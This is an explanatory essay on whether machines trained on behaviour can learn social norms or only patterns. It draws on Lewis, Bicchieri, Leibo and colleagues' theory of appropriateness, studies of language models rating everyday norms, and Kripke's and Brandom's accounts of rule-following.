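# Can machines learn social norms, or only patterns of behaviour?

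## Regularities, conventions and social norms

Social norms are informal standards by which a group treats behaviour as correct or incorrect. Examples include waiting one's turn, returning a favour and not staring at strangers. People learn many of these norms by living among others who follow them and noticing what happens to those who do not. Machines learn about human conduct from records of what people do and write. Researchers disagree about whether a machine trained this way can learn the norms themselves or only the patterns of behaviour that go with them.

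On a winter morning, nearly everyone who comes into a café wears a coat, and nearly everyone joins the queue. Nobody reacts when one customer arrives in a T-shirt, but when another walks past the line to the counter, people glare, mutter and tell him where the end of the queue is. Someone who only counted how many people did each thing would record two equally common habits, yet the group requires only the queueing.

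Both habits are regularities, which are things most members of a group do, whether or not anyone minds if they stop. A convention is a regularity that people keep up because others do, or because of precedent. A social norm involves a standard of correctness. People usually uphold it with sanctions, which are any responses that encourage or discourage behaviour, from a frown to exclusion or a fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* uses "norm" in much the same way, for a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden.

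### Lewis on convention

Suppose the café's queue always runs along the left wall. The right wall would do just as well, and nobody cares which it is so long as there is one line. This is a coordination problem: several arrangements would work, and each person wants to do whatever fits with what the others do. With 1 for joining the line everyone else is in and 0 for standing alone, the payoffs look like this (the newcomer's first, the other customers' second):

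| | Others use the left wall | Others use the right wall |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer goes left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Newcomer goes right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two of the four cells are equilibria, combinations of choices in which nobody could do better by switching alone. The philosopher David Lewis based his account of convention on situations of this kind in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view in philosophy.

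The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition. For a regularity in a recurring situation to be a convention, everyone must conform to it and expect everyone else to. People must have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and everyone must want full conformity if at least all but one conform. There must also be an alternative regularity that people would have wanted to keep to in the same way if it had been the practice. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed "everyone" to allow for exceptions.

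Conventions persist largely through precedent. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. It became the practice among residents for the original caller to ring back while the other party waited, though the reverse would have worked as well. New residents heard about the practice or learned it through experience, and it lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs ended.

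The choice of wall is a convention by this definition. Wearing a coat is not, because nobody wears one to match the other customers. Waiting one's turn does not seem to be a convention either, at least ignoring how people react to queue-jumpers. Each person wants to follow a convention in Lewis's sense given that the others follow it, but someone who only wants coffee does best by pushing in when everyone else is waiting patiently.

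Conventions and norms are harder to separate than this suggests. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because once people expect and prefer that a person conform, they are likely to reproach anyone who fails to. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough. She argued that rational agents could keep a convention going without ever treating it as a standard or enforcing it, so Lewis's account misses something essential to convention. In the café, a customer who starts a second line along the right wall may well hear "the queue's over here", and it is not obvious whether that is a reproach or help.

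### Bicchieri's two conditions

*The Grammar of Society* (2006), by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, gives the most exact definition of a social norm in wide use. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first, an empirical expectation, is that the person believes enough others follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that she believes enough others expect her to follow it. In a stronger version of the second condition, she also believes that they want her to conform and may sanction her.

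Either version is enough on Bicchieri's account, so not every norm involves sanctions. Some people comply because they fear a reaction or hope to please, while others find the expectation reasonable and would comply with nobody watching. Her later chapter *Diagnosing Norms* defines the normative condition a little more strictly, as a belief that others think one *ought* to conform, where the "ought" is more than prudent advice.

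The customer expects other people to wear coats and, if asked, would say they expect the same of her. But she wears her coat because she is cold, and neither belief affects that choice. Bicchieri, whose own example is the winter coat in Pittsburgh, saw something close to a natural experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, where she taught. Many computer students there went about in the snow in T-shirts, shorts and flip-flops, and their colleagues thought them odd and kept their own coats on. The normative condition also fails. If the customer went without a coat, a friend might tell her that she ought to dress warmly, but out of concern for her health, and the friend would not punish her for ignoring the advice. Bicchieri calls a pattern like this a custom.

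Both conditions matter in the queue. The customer waits partly because she expects others to wait; if the whole line surged forward, she would probably surge too. She also believes that the people behind her think she ought to wait and might do something about it if she didn't. *Diagnosing Norms* reports an experiment in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent students to cut into lines at ticket counters. In more than half the cases people reacted very negatively, with dirty looks, protests and sometimes shoves. In the rest they did not, so a newcomer who watched a single intrusion could easily draw the wrong lesson from it.

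Game theory shows what the norm changes. Write C for waiting and D for pushing in, with the customer's own act first and the others' second. A customer who cares only about speed ranks the outcomes

DC > CC > DD > CD.

Her favourite is to push in while others wait, and her worst outcome is to wait while others push in. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which D pays better whatever the others do. For someone who follows the norm and whose two expectations hold, Bicchieri gives a different ranking:

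CC > DD > DC > CD.

Pushing in past people who are waiting now ranks third instead of first. Each person now does best by doing what the others do, whether that is waiting or pushing in. The norm has turned a conflict of interest into a coordination problem with the same basic structure as the choice of wall. An observer who arrives once the norm is established therefore sees two practices that people keep up as long as others do, and may be unable to tell them apart until somebody breaks one.

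None of this requires the customer to deliberate, and most people in a queue are thinking about something else. Bicchieri offers the definition as a rational reconstruction, and treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that may become apparent only when something disturbs them.

### What people do and what they approve of

Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what most people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of. Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for behaviour that people prefer *because* they expect others to engage in it, such as following a fashion. Wearing a coat doesn't count under her definition. This report follows the more common usage, in which anything most people do counts, so wearing a coat is a descriptive norm but not an injunctive one, while queuing is both.

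The two kinds of norm are separate, so they can also conflict. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that stores them in different slots, one for how often people do something and one for whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. Their example of a mismatch is cheating, which is quite common but which few people would call permissible. Suppose the café is short of staff for a fortnight and most customers push in, while those still waiting keep glaring at them. The group still treats queue-jumping as wrong, but anyone who inferred the rule from how often people push in would conclude that it is socially accepted.

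On Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist even when few people follow it, as long as enough people would follow it if their expectations were met. She cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers. Turnbull reported that they mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could create a debt by offering help, and that they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing. Hardly anyone was seen to reciprocate, but this secrecy is difficult to explain without a norm of reciprocity. Lewis's account fits neglected rules less well. Gilbert gives the example of a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, which few members still follow. Because Lewis requires near-complete conformity, he has to say that the convention no longer exists.

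Prohibitions raise a related problem. Nobody in the café sits down uninvited at a stranger's table, and nobody orders nine glasses of water. Both acts are missing from the record, the first because people would object and the second because nobody thinks of doing it. Bicchieri argues that we cannot tell from an act's absence whether it is prohibited unless we find out what people believe and expect.

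Silence can be just as hard to interpret when the act does occur. Olson and Forbus imagine a child on a first visit to a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. The visitor looks around for disapproval, but no one responds. The silence is decent evidence that throwing shells isn't prohibited, but it doesn't show whether doing so is optional or whether customers are supposed to do it.

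Whether a practice is a norm depends on how the people in a particular group relate to it, not on the act itself. "Dress-down Friday" at an office may be a fashion that anyone can ignore, while a Los Angeles gang may punish a member for wearing the wrong clothes. A club next door to the café might turn away a customer who arrives without a jacket. A learner who moves from one group to another therefore cannot assume that the same norms apply.

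### What training on prediction rewards

A model trained to predict behaviour is given a record up to some point and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Training rewards it for giving a high probability to what actually happened. Large language models learn this way from text. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) describe them as continuing a text by exploiting statistical regularities in language, but avoid claiming that a statistical regularity amounts to a norm.

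Suppose that 95 of every 100 customers at a café wear a coat and 95 join the queue, but the regulars object only to queue-jumping. A model that predicts only each customer's next act does best by giving each of these acts a probability of 95 per cent. At a second café with the same frequencies, the regulars shun people without coats but don't mind queue-jumping. The same predictions would score equally well there, so predicting the next act does not by itself require knowing whether the group permits it. What is common and what is permitted often coincide, because people tend to avoid what others punish, but the training signal does not distinguish an act that is rare because it is forbidden from one that is merely unusual.

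The argument is narrower than it may look, because a fuller record also includes the glares people give someone who pushes in. A model that can anticipate those glares is better at predicting what happens next. Text also contains many explicit instructions and complaints, such as "you should wait your turn". Much of the dispute is about whether a model that predicts the glare has thereby learned the norm or only another regularity.

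The quality of the record also matters. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, interviewed in AI2050's *Community Perspective*, points out that people take in a lot while doing something else. On a bus to work, for example, they notice how others respond to bad language, or to nobody giving up a seat for a pregnant passenger. She complains that AI systems carry out tasks cut off from such live reactions.

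One proposed remedy draws on meta-learning, which trains a system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new task of the same kind from little evidence. For norms, the system would train on communities with different rules, in the hope that it could work out the rules of an unfamiliar café after watching only a few customers.

### Five views of what learning a norm takes

Some hold that a norm is a pattern in what people do and how others respond, so a good enough predictor can learn it. Others argue that following a norm takes a participant who answers to it and can be held to it, partly because any finite run of behaviour fits more than one rule. A third position emphasises sanctions. The learner has to detect them, connect them with the behaviour that prompted them and adjust what it does. Other researchers treat norms as rules to be inferred, with the learner weighing candidate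 rules against what it observes. The proposal to train machines across many communities is based on the idea that they should learn how to learn norms, since no fixed set of norms will hold everywhere.

These views differ on what would count as evidence that a system's behaviour changes with what a group requires, and not just with what is common. They also differ on what current systems do when tested on this distinction.

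## The view that norms are patterns and prediction can learn them

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his co-authors have given the most detailed account of the idea that a norm is a pattern which a good predictor can learn. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024) asks how people know what is appropriate with friends, with family or at the office, and how an AI system could know it too. It models people on AI systems and uses ideas about people to think about AI systems. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2026) revises the theory, focuses it on people and extends it to reasoning.

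The main assumption is that each person's brain contains something that works like a large language model, already trained on the language and culture of a society. People act by completing patterns. In any situation they predict, usually without noticing, what someone like them would do, and then do it. A newcomer to the café recognises the situation as a queue and herself as a customer, and goes to the end of the line because that is what customers do.

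### How an actor decides

The formal model has an actor, which receives an observation *o* and responds with an action *a*, both of them strings of text. The actor has a memory *M*, a store of earlier episodes, and a pattern-completion network *p*, which assigns probabilities to continuations of a text. Between observing and acting it fills a workspace with short pieces of text called assemblies, which can be thoughts, goals or recollections. To produce the next assembly, the actor can turn the workspace so far into a prompt, using a framing function φ, and let the network continue it:

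z⁽ᵏ⁾ ~ p( · | φ(o, z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) )

Alternatively, the actor can search the memory for the episode most similar to a query and copy it into the workspace. A final prompt, such as "What does Alice do next?", produces the action, and the whole episode then goes into memory. The actor never has to score its options by how much reward they would bring.

Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden has a similar but stronger effect, and this memory would come to mind in many more situations. If there were a plate on the table instead of a banana, Alice would not need a memory to know not to eat it,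 because the network's weights already contain that knowledge.

Bob's request and the prohibition work in the same way here, because each is text that makes one continuation less likely. They differ in strength and in how widely they apply. If a rule also differs from a request in kind, the model's account of that difference has to come from the definitions of convention, sanction and norm.

### Convention, sanction and norm

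The theory follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan in treating a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. It does not require Lewis's conditions about preferences and common knowledge. An actor is sensitive to convention if changing its relevant memories of somebody doing *a*, so that the person did *a′* instead, would make the actor less likely to do *a* and more likely to do *a′*. The version of the definition that takes account of context also requires the probability of *a′* to rise steadily with the fraction *f* of memories changed.

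The two acts must differ in meaning. Two wordings count as equivalent in a context *c* if swapping one for the other, which gives a context *c′*, hardly changes what the network predicts:

D_KL[ p( · | c) ‖ p( · | c′) ] < ε

Here D_KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and ε is a small threshold.

The choice of wall passes the memory test easily, but wearing a coat is a harder case. The general definition covers any pair of acts, so an actor that satisfies it would become less likely to wear a coat if its memories were edited so that everyone in them wore T-shirts. Bicchieri's colleagues in Pittsburgh saw many people wearing T-shirts in the snow and still wore their coats. A defender of the theory can reply that memories of being cold also shape the prediction, but then the test needs a way to determine how much of an act is due to precedent.

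Sanctions are words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. Formally, a sanction *s* is socially caused information that makes act *a* more likely than act *a′* when, without *s* in the context, *a′* would have been more likely. The actor therefore has to interpret a sanction, using meanings it has learned, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning is a number that the system tries to increase. This difference matters most for bystanders. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister never hears the remark.

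Taken literally, the formula counts too many things as sanctions. Suppose a customer is about to order apple cake and the barista mentions that it has run out. The remark is socially caused and makes the customer more likely to order only coffee, but nobody has disapproved of anything. The informal definition excludes the remark because it requires approval or disapproval, but the formal one specifies these only by their effect on what happens next. Leibo and colleagues hold that communities settle by convention which acts count as sanctions. This is plausible for a rude gesture, but the network still has to work out which remarks count.

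The definition of a norm combines the other two. In context *c*, choosing *a* over *a′* is normative when at least one convention of generic scope approves of choosing *a* or disapproves of choosing *a′*. A convention has generic scope if it holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers to one another. A family's way of celebrating birthdays has narrow scope, so it doesn't produce a norm in this sense. Neither does an arrangement between friends to take turns paying for dinner.

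For a behaviour to be normative, the sanctioning has to be conventional, but the behaviour itself does not. Suppose 80 of every 100 customers at the café leave their empty cups on the table and 20 carry them back to the counter. The regulars frown at anyone who leaves a cup. They picked up the frowning from earlier regulars, and if the earlier regulars had instead frowned at people who got in the staff's way at the counter, today's regulars would do the same. The frowning is therefore a convention, and the regulars frown at strangers too, which makes carrying the cup back normative. But the 20 who carry their cups back are avoiding a frown, and would do it even if they had never seen anyone else carry a cup. Precedent doesn't explain their behaviour, so carrying the cup back is not a convention. A model trained only on what customers do with their cups would learn that 80 per cent leave them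 on the table, but it would not learn the norm.

Bicchieri would probably also call this a norm if the customers had the right expectations. Her account allows norms that nobody enforces, which Leibo and colleagues rule out by definition. But their account needs no claims about what the customers prefer or believe about one another. They also conjecture that populations with established norms will tend to keep them and that newcomers will adopt them by watching who gets sanctioned.

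### Norms in memory and norms in the weights

The theory separates explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which people can follow and recognise but cannot state as a single standard. Laws and proverbs are explicit. The norm for how close to stand in conversation is implicit, because people from the same culture agree on when somebody is too close, but few could state the rule.

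Newly learned explicit norms are stored in memory as text and affect behaviour only when the actor retrieves them into the workspace. This corresponds to in-context learning, in which a language model adapts to instructions or a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Implicit norms are stored in the weights, which are shaped by repeated exposure. The theory compares the two with a well-known account of human memory, in which the hippocampus quickly records particular episodes and the neocortex slowly absorbs what they have in common. With enough rehearsal, an explicit norm can move into the weights and become automatic. The theory does not specify how the weights should change. Training on the next observation is one possibility, but the choice is left to later experiments.

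The distinction between explicit and implicit norms leads to a prediction about distraction. Applying an explicit norm takes a chain of reasoning, which a second task, such as holding a string of digits in mind, keeps interrupting. An implicit norm needs only a short completion, so people should still be able to follow it while distracted. The authors also think that implicit norms usually override explicit ones when the two conflict. Someone who feels obliged to give to a distant charity can talk herself out of it by recalling that richer people give nothing, but argument does little to change a habit of standing at the proper distance from others. They see the same thing in language models, where changing the weights produces a behaviour more reliably than asking for it in a prompt.

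If that is right, a machine is likely to do poorly in an unfamiliar community. The norms of the culture it was trained on are in its weights, but it can get the new café's norms, at least at first, only from its context. Where the two conflict, the theory itself suggests that the machine will follow the old norm.

### What the theory claims to explain

Leibo and colleagues set out to account for five facts about norms:

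- **Context dependence.** What is appropriate varies with the situation, the role and the culture. In the theory, all of these are in the workspace when the actor predicts what to do.
- **Arbitrariness.** Many norms could have been otherwise. Any pattern of sanctioning can become conventional, including a pointless one.
- **Automaticity.** People mostly behave appropriately without thinking about it, because the completion is short and highly probable.
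- **Dynamism.** Norms sometimes change quickly. New precedents alter everyone's predictions, which produces more new precedents. In one experiment the authors cite, a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority reached about a quarter of its members.
- **Sanctioning.** People uphold norms by approving and disapproving.

The last of these follows from the definition of a norm, as the authors say, so it is hardly a separate success. Rival theories can also explain the others. The case for this theory therefore depends largely on its being simpler than its rivals.

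Its targets are rational-choice theories, which explain norms by assuming that people maximise some reward or utility, and treat sanctions as changes to the payoffs. Such a theory needs a maximising mechanism and a set of payoffs that the modeller has to supply for each situation. Swapping two payoffs can reverse the conclusions, as it did when Bicchieri's queue turned from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Pattern completion is a single mechanism, and the authors argue that it can produce maximising behaviour in situations where that is appropriate. A workspace that contains the goal of increasing quarterly profits will tend to continue with profitable actions. On this view, weighing up consequences is itself a norm, which economists learn and enforce on each other, for instance by rejecting papers that ignore it.

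They also cite a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, whose bows provide most of their community's meat. The makers did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or what the elders had taught them. That looks more like completing a cultural pattern than solving an engineering problem. The view also accounts well for changing preferences. A model with fixed tastes has trouble explaining why someone moves from rock music to electronic music, whereas a pattern completer's tastes change with its memories and company.

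The simplicity argument is less convincing than the examples. It counts mechanisms, but the theory's one mechanism contains a network whose many weights already encode most of a culture, including much of what a theory of norms might be expected to explain. The authors concede that they have little to say about where culture first came from. The theory also risks explaining too much, since almost any behaviour completes some pattern. It makes definite predictions only when something independent fixes what *p* contains. The authors suggest that a language model trained on enough of a culture's text can stand in for *p*, and researchers can test whether it does.

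### Predicting what people find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that prediction can learn norms. The researchers combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In 2023, 555 people in the United States had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked four language models to estimate each scenario's average rating five times, then compared each model's average distance from the group mean with each participant's.

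| Model | Average error (points) | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The estimates also closely tracked how the human averages varied between scenarios. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of that variation, and those of the three newer models accounted for between 82 and 91 per cent.

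"Better than every participant" overstates the result somewhat, because the models estimated the average rating while the participants gave their own. Someone who thinks kissing at the cinema is fine, but knows that others don't, would give it an 8 and score badly. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They argue that the comparison is still meaningful because people rating appropriateness mostly report a shared standard, but they suggest giving people and models the same task in future. They also credit the result to statistical learning from language alone. But companies train these models further after the text-prediction stage, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer, so the study can't isolate what prediction contributed.

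The four models tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. All four overrated the appropriateness of kissing at the cinema, which people rated 4.57, and underrated mumbling there, which people rated 4.00 and every model rated below 2. Mumbling is inappropriate in most places but may be considerate during a film. Three of the four also rated reading in church well below the human average, perhaps because participants had a hymn book in mind and the models' ratings reflected reading a novel.

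GPT-4.5 gave reading on a downtown pavement 7.64, while people gave it 4.45. It is hard to imagine anyone objecting to this behaviour. Participants may have marked it down because it is unusual, or because they imagined the reader walking into people. If they marked it down for being unusual, the human ratings mix how common a behaviour is with how much people approve of it, and a model can match those ratings without separating the two.

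Part of the same team later ran a much harder test. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate the average for each society. For all four models, the estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as the measured ones. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Their estimates had average correlations with the survey of 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

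Prompting in local languages helped a little. None of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers were closest to their own answers for the United States, except in one case where those were second closest.

About 70 per cent of the survey's respondents were students, and none of the samples was nationally representative, although asking GPT-5 specifically about students made almost no difference. Eriksson and colleagues also cannot tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. Still, the theory puts context dependence first among its five facts, and culture is a large part of context. The models did best on behaviour that people tend to find vulgar. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing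 and 0.07 for talking. One explanation the researchers offer is that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, these models have learned best the differences that people write about, which leaves out much of what the theory calls implicit norms.

### What is common and what is ideal

If a model learns norms as well as habits from prediction, it should be possible to elicit each separately. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model's spontaneous answers stay close to the average or shift towards the ideal. They asked GPT-4 for the average amount of various things, such as hours of television a day, then for the ideal amount, then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the spontaneous number fell on the ideal side of the average.

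That experiment is weak evidence, because the spontaneous answers were often close to 3 regardless of the question. GPT-4 gave about 3 minutes of social media a day and fewer than 4 calories. For many bad habits the ideal was zero and the average was well above 3, so an answer of 3 automatically fell on the ideal side of the average.

A second experiment avoids the problem by using an invented hobby, "glubbing". The prompt listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. In one condition it described glubbing as healthy and gave higher grades to people who did more. In another it described glubbing as harmful and reversed the grades. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both. When it was asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers averaged 46.7 hours in the healthy condition and 36.5 in the harmful one. The answers did not shift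 significantly when there were no grades or when the grades were random.

The abstract of a later version, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports the same drift for concepts in public health and economics. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers a possible rival explanation, tracing poor samples to a fault in how instruction-tuned models draw them. Such a fault could easily explain the many 3s, but it would not by itself explain why the glubbing answers moved down when more glubbing was bad and did not move when the grades were random.

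So GPT-4 could report what was common when asked directly, but its spontaneous answers mixed in what was good. People do this too, according to the psychological studies on which Sivaprasad and colleagues modelled their experiments, though the model's drift on the everyday categories was unrelated to people's. The mixture is compatible with Leibo's theory, since "what does a person such as I do?" is already ambiguous between the typical and the proper. It is a problem for a learner in a new community, because a spontaneous answer doesn't reliably show either what people do or what they require.

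The ideal in these experiments isn't a social norm, either. Doctors recommend glubbing because it is healthy, and nobody expects it of anyone else. This is like the friend's advice to wear a coat. The experiment shows that a model can learn from its context that more of something is better, but not that it can learn that a group will hold its members to it.

### Predicting acts or predicting reactions

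Defenders of the pattern view have a good reply to the example of the two cafés with identical habits and different rules. Sanctions are part of the pattern, so a model that also predicts how the regulars at each café respond to what people do can tell the two apart. By Leibo and colleagues' definition, the difference between those two patterns of response is the difference between the two sets of norms. Much of the disagreement over whether prediction can teach norms may then be about whether the learner has to predict acts or reactions to acts.

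The reply works only if the data include people's reactions to violations. This is difficult for strict norms, because if nobody jumps the queue, there are no reactions to record. Even when someone does, people often don't object, as Milgram's students found. Complaints, advice columns and fiction can make up some of the shortfall for a model trained on text, which probably helps to explain the American results. Such a model has less evidence of norms that people follow without discussing them.

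Ratings of appropriateness are closer to reactions than to acts, but they are not reactions. A participant who rates mumbling at the cinema a 2 might still say nothing when someone mumbles through an entire film. To show that a model predicts sanctions, researchers would need evidence of who objects, to what and how strongly, in a setting where what people commonly do differs from what they are required to do.

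A predictor would also have to distinguish the regulars' disapproval from the barista's news about the cake, since both change what a customer is likely to do. A good enough predictor might manage this, because the two tend to have different consequences: a customer who ignores the frown may get a sharper one, while a customer who orders the cake anyway is told the same thing again. Some philosophers would accept this and still deny that the predictor follows a norm, because it can predict every glare without regarding any of its own acts as a mistake.

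## The view that following a norm takes a participant who answers to it

Suppose a woman in a flat across the street has watched the café's queue for years. She can predict every glare, but nobody glares at her, and nothing she does at her window breaks the café's rules. Philosophers who deny that prediction is enough for following a norm make two main points about someone like her. First, everything she has seen fits more than one rule, so her observations alone don't settle which rule the customers follow. Second, she takes no part in the practice, because the regulars never correct her and she makes no claims that they could challenge.

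Both points draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Section 201 presents the paradox that a rule cannot determine what anyone should do, because any act fits the rule on some interpretation. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke turned this into an argument about addition. Most later discussion starts from Kripke's version, though many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein would have accepted it.

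### Plus and quus

Suppose a pupil has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but he suggests that what she has meant by "plus" all along is a different function, called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

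| Problem | Answer if she meant plus | Answer if she meant quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every answer the pupil has given so far fits both functions. Kripke concedes that the sceptic's suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about the pupil should make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is.

She might say that she learned a general procedure: count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which matches counting for every heap she has dealt with so far. He can reinterpret any further instruction she cites in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that the missing fact must both make it true that she meant plus and show why 125 is the answer she *ought* to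 give.

The same thing can happen with a queue. Suppose no line at the café has ever had more than 20 people in it. "Go to the end of the line" fits everything the customers have done. So does "go to the end of the line if it has 20 people or fewer, and otherwise go straight to the counter". A model trained only on what those customers did has no data that favours the first rule over the second.

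This differs from ordinary doubt about induction. Someone who doubts induction accepts that there is a fact about what the next customers will do, but asks how anyone could know it from past cases. Kripke's sceptic lets the pupil remember everything she has done and know everything about her own mind. If she still can't find a fact that singles out plus, her problem isn't a lack of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reads the argument this way, but notes that some philosophers disagree.

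The argument shows that finite past use fits indefinitely many rules, and that further use never narrows them down to one. But it doesn't follow that nobody means anything by "plus", a conclusion Kripke himself called "insane and intolerable".

One reply is that plus is simpler than quus. David Lewis argued in 1983 that adding large numbers, unlike quadding them, is going on in the same way as before, so addition is the more natural thing to intend. Critics object that people don't work out what they mean by "plus" by comparing hypotheses for simplicity, and they doubt that naturalness applies to mathematical functions. The first objection matters less for a machine, because a built-in preference for simple rules could lead it to the rule people follow, even if simplicity isn't what makes that rule the right one.

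### Dispositions and communities

According to another reply, the pupil meant plus because of what she would have answered if asked. She was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. This reply fits language models well, because a trained network assigns probabilities to continuations of prompts that nobody has typed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three problems with the dispositional account. One is that a pupil's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for any human brain to take in, so the pupil's dispositions also fit a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass on earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri too, though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would still be the same kind of object there, whereas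 a pupil who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

A second problem concerns mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. If he means plus, he is wrong. But if he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, he means a function other than plus, and his answer is correct. Jared Warren proposes counting only the answers people would give in normal conditions, when they are sober and rested. Critics reply that a sober and rested person might still mean something other than plus, and that ruling this out requires assuming what the theory was meant to explain. The remaining problem is that meaning plus is supposed to settle what someone should say, and a disposition concerns only what she will say.

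The idea that norms are completed patterns has to account for mistakes. If a model predicts that someone like itself would push to the front of the queue, and then does so, its prediction was accurate. The act is a mistake only if it breaks a standard that comes from outside the model's own dispositions.

In Kripke's view, we are justified in saying that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with ours often enough and his errors look like slips in a procedure we recognise. If a customer asks for five red apples and the grocer counts out five, we can say that they both mean five by "five". Someone who has lived alone on an island since birth has nobody to disagree with him, so whatever seems right to him is right and he can't make a mistake. Kripke was describing when people are entitled to say that someone follows a rule, and why saying so is useful to them. He didn't claim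 to have found the fact that the sceptic asked for.

Blackburn objected that a community is also finite, so its members' combined dispositions fit both plus and some variant of quus, and whatever seems right to the whole community is right. This is a serious difficulty for addition, since a whole community could surely get a sum wrong. It seems less serious for queuing. If nobody at the café minded customers walking to the front, even on reflection, it is hard to see how doing so could break one of the café's norms.

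Individual reactions can be mistaken, though. Suppose a regular glares at a woman who walks past the line, and the customer next to him points out that she is collecting an order she has already paid for. He was wrong to glare, and may apologise. The customers correct each other's reactions as well as each other's queuing, so an observer who just counts glares could get the norm wrong.

### Keeping score

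Robert Brandom developed an account of meaning from practices of this kind in *Making It Explicit*. He holds that people establish norms by treating what others do as correct or incorrect. Someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others judge whether she is entitled to it. They keep score of what each person is committed to and entitled to, and update it as people give reasons and ask for them.

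Suppose a customer says, "I was here before him." She is now committed to having arrived earlier and to whatever follows from that, such as having been in the café when he walked in. People who saw her arrive treat her as entitled to the claim. The man says he never saw her. She can reply that she was at the table by the window and that the barista will confirm it, or she can give way. If she does neither, the others stop treating her as entitled to the claim and will probably trust her less next time. They also keep score on the man, who will lose credit if the barista backs her up.

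Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies Brandom's account to language models. On this account, a participant undertakes a commitment only if others can challenge what she does, sanction her and withdraw her entitlements, and she bears the consequences. To count as a participant, a machine would therefore have to give reasons when challenged, retract claims it couldn't support and assess what others did. It would have to treat some of its own acts as wrong, not just improbable. People would also have to hold the machine itself, and not the company that runs it, to what it said.

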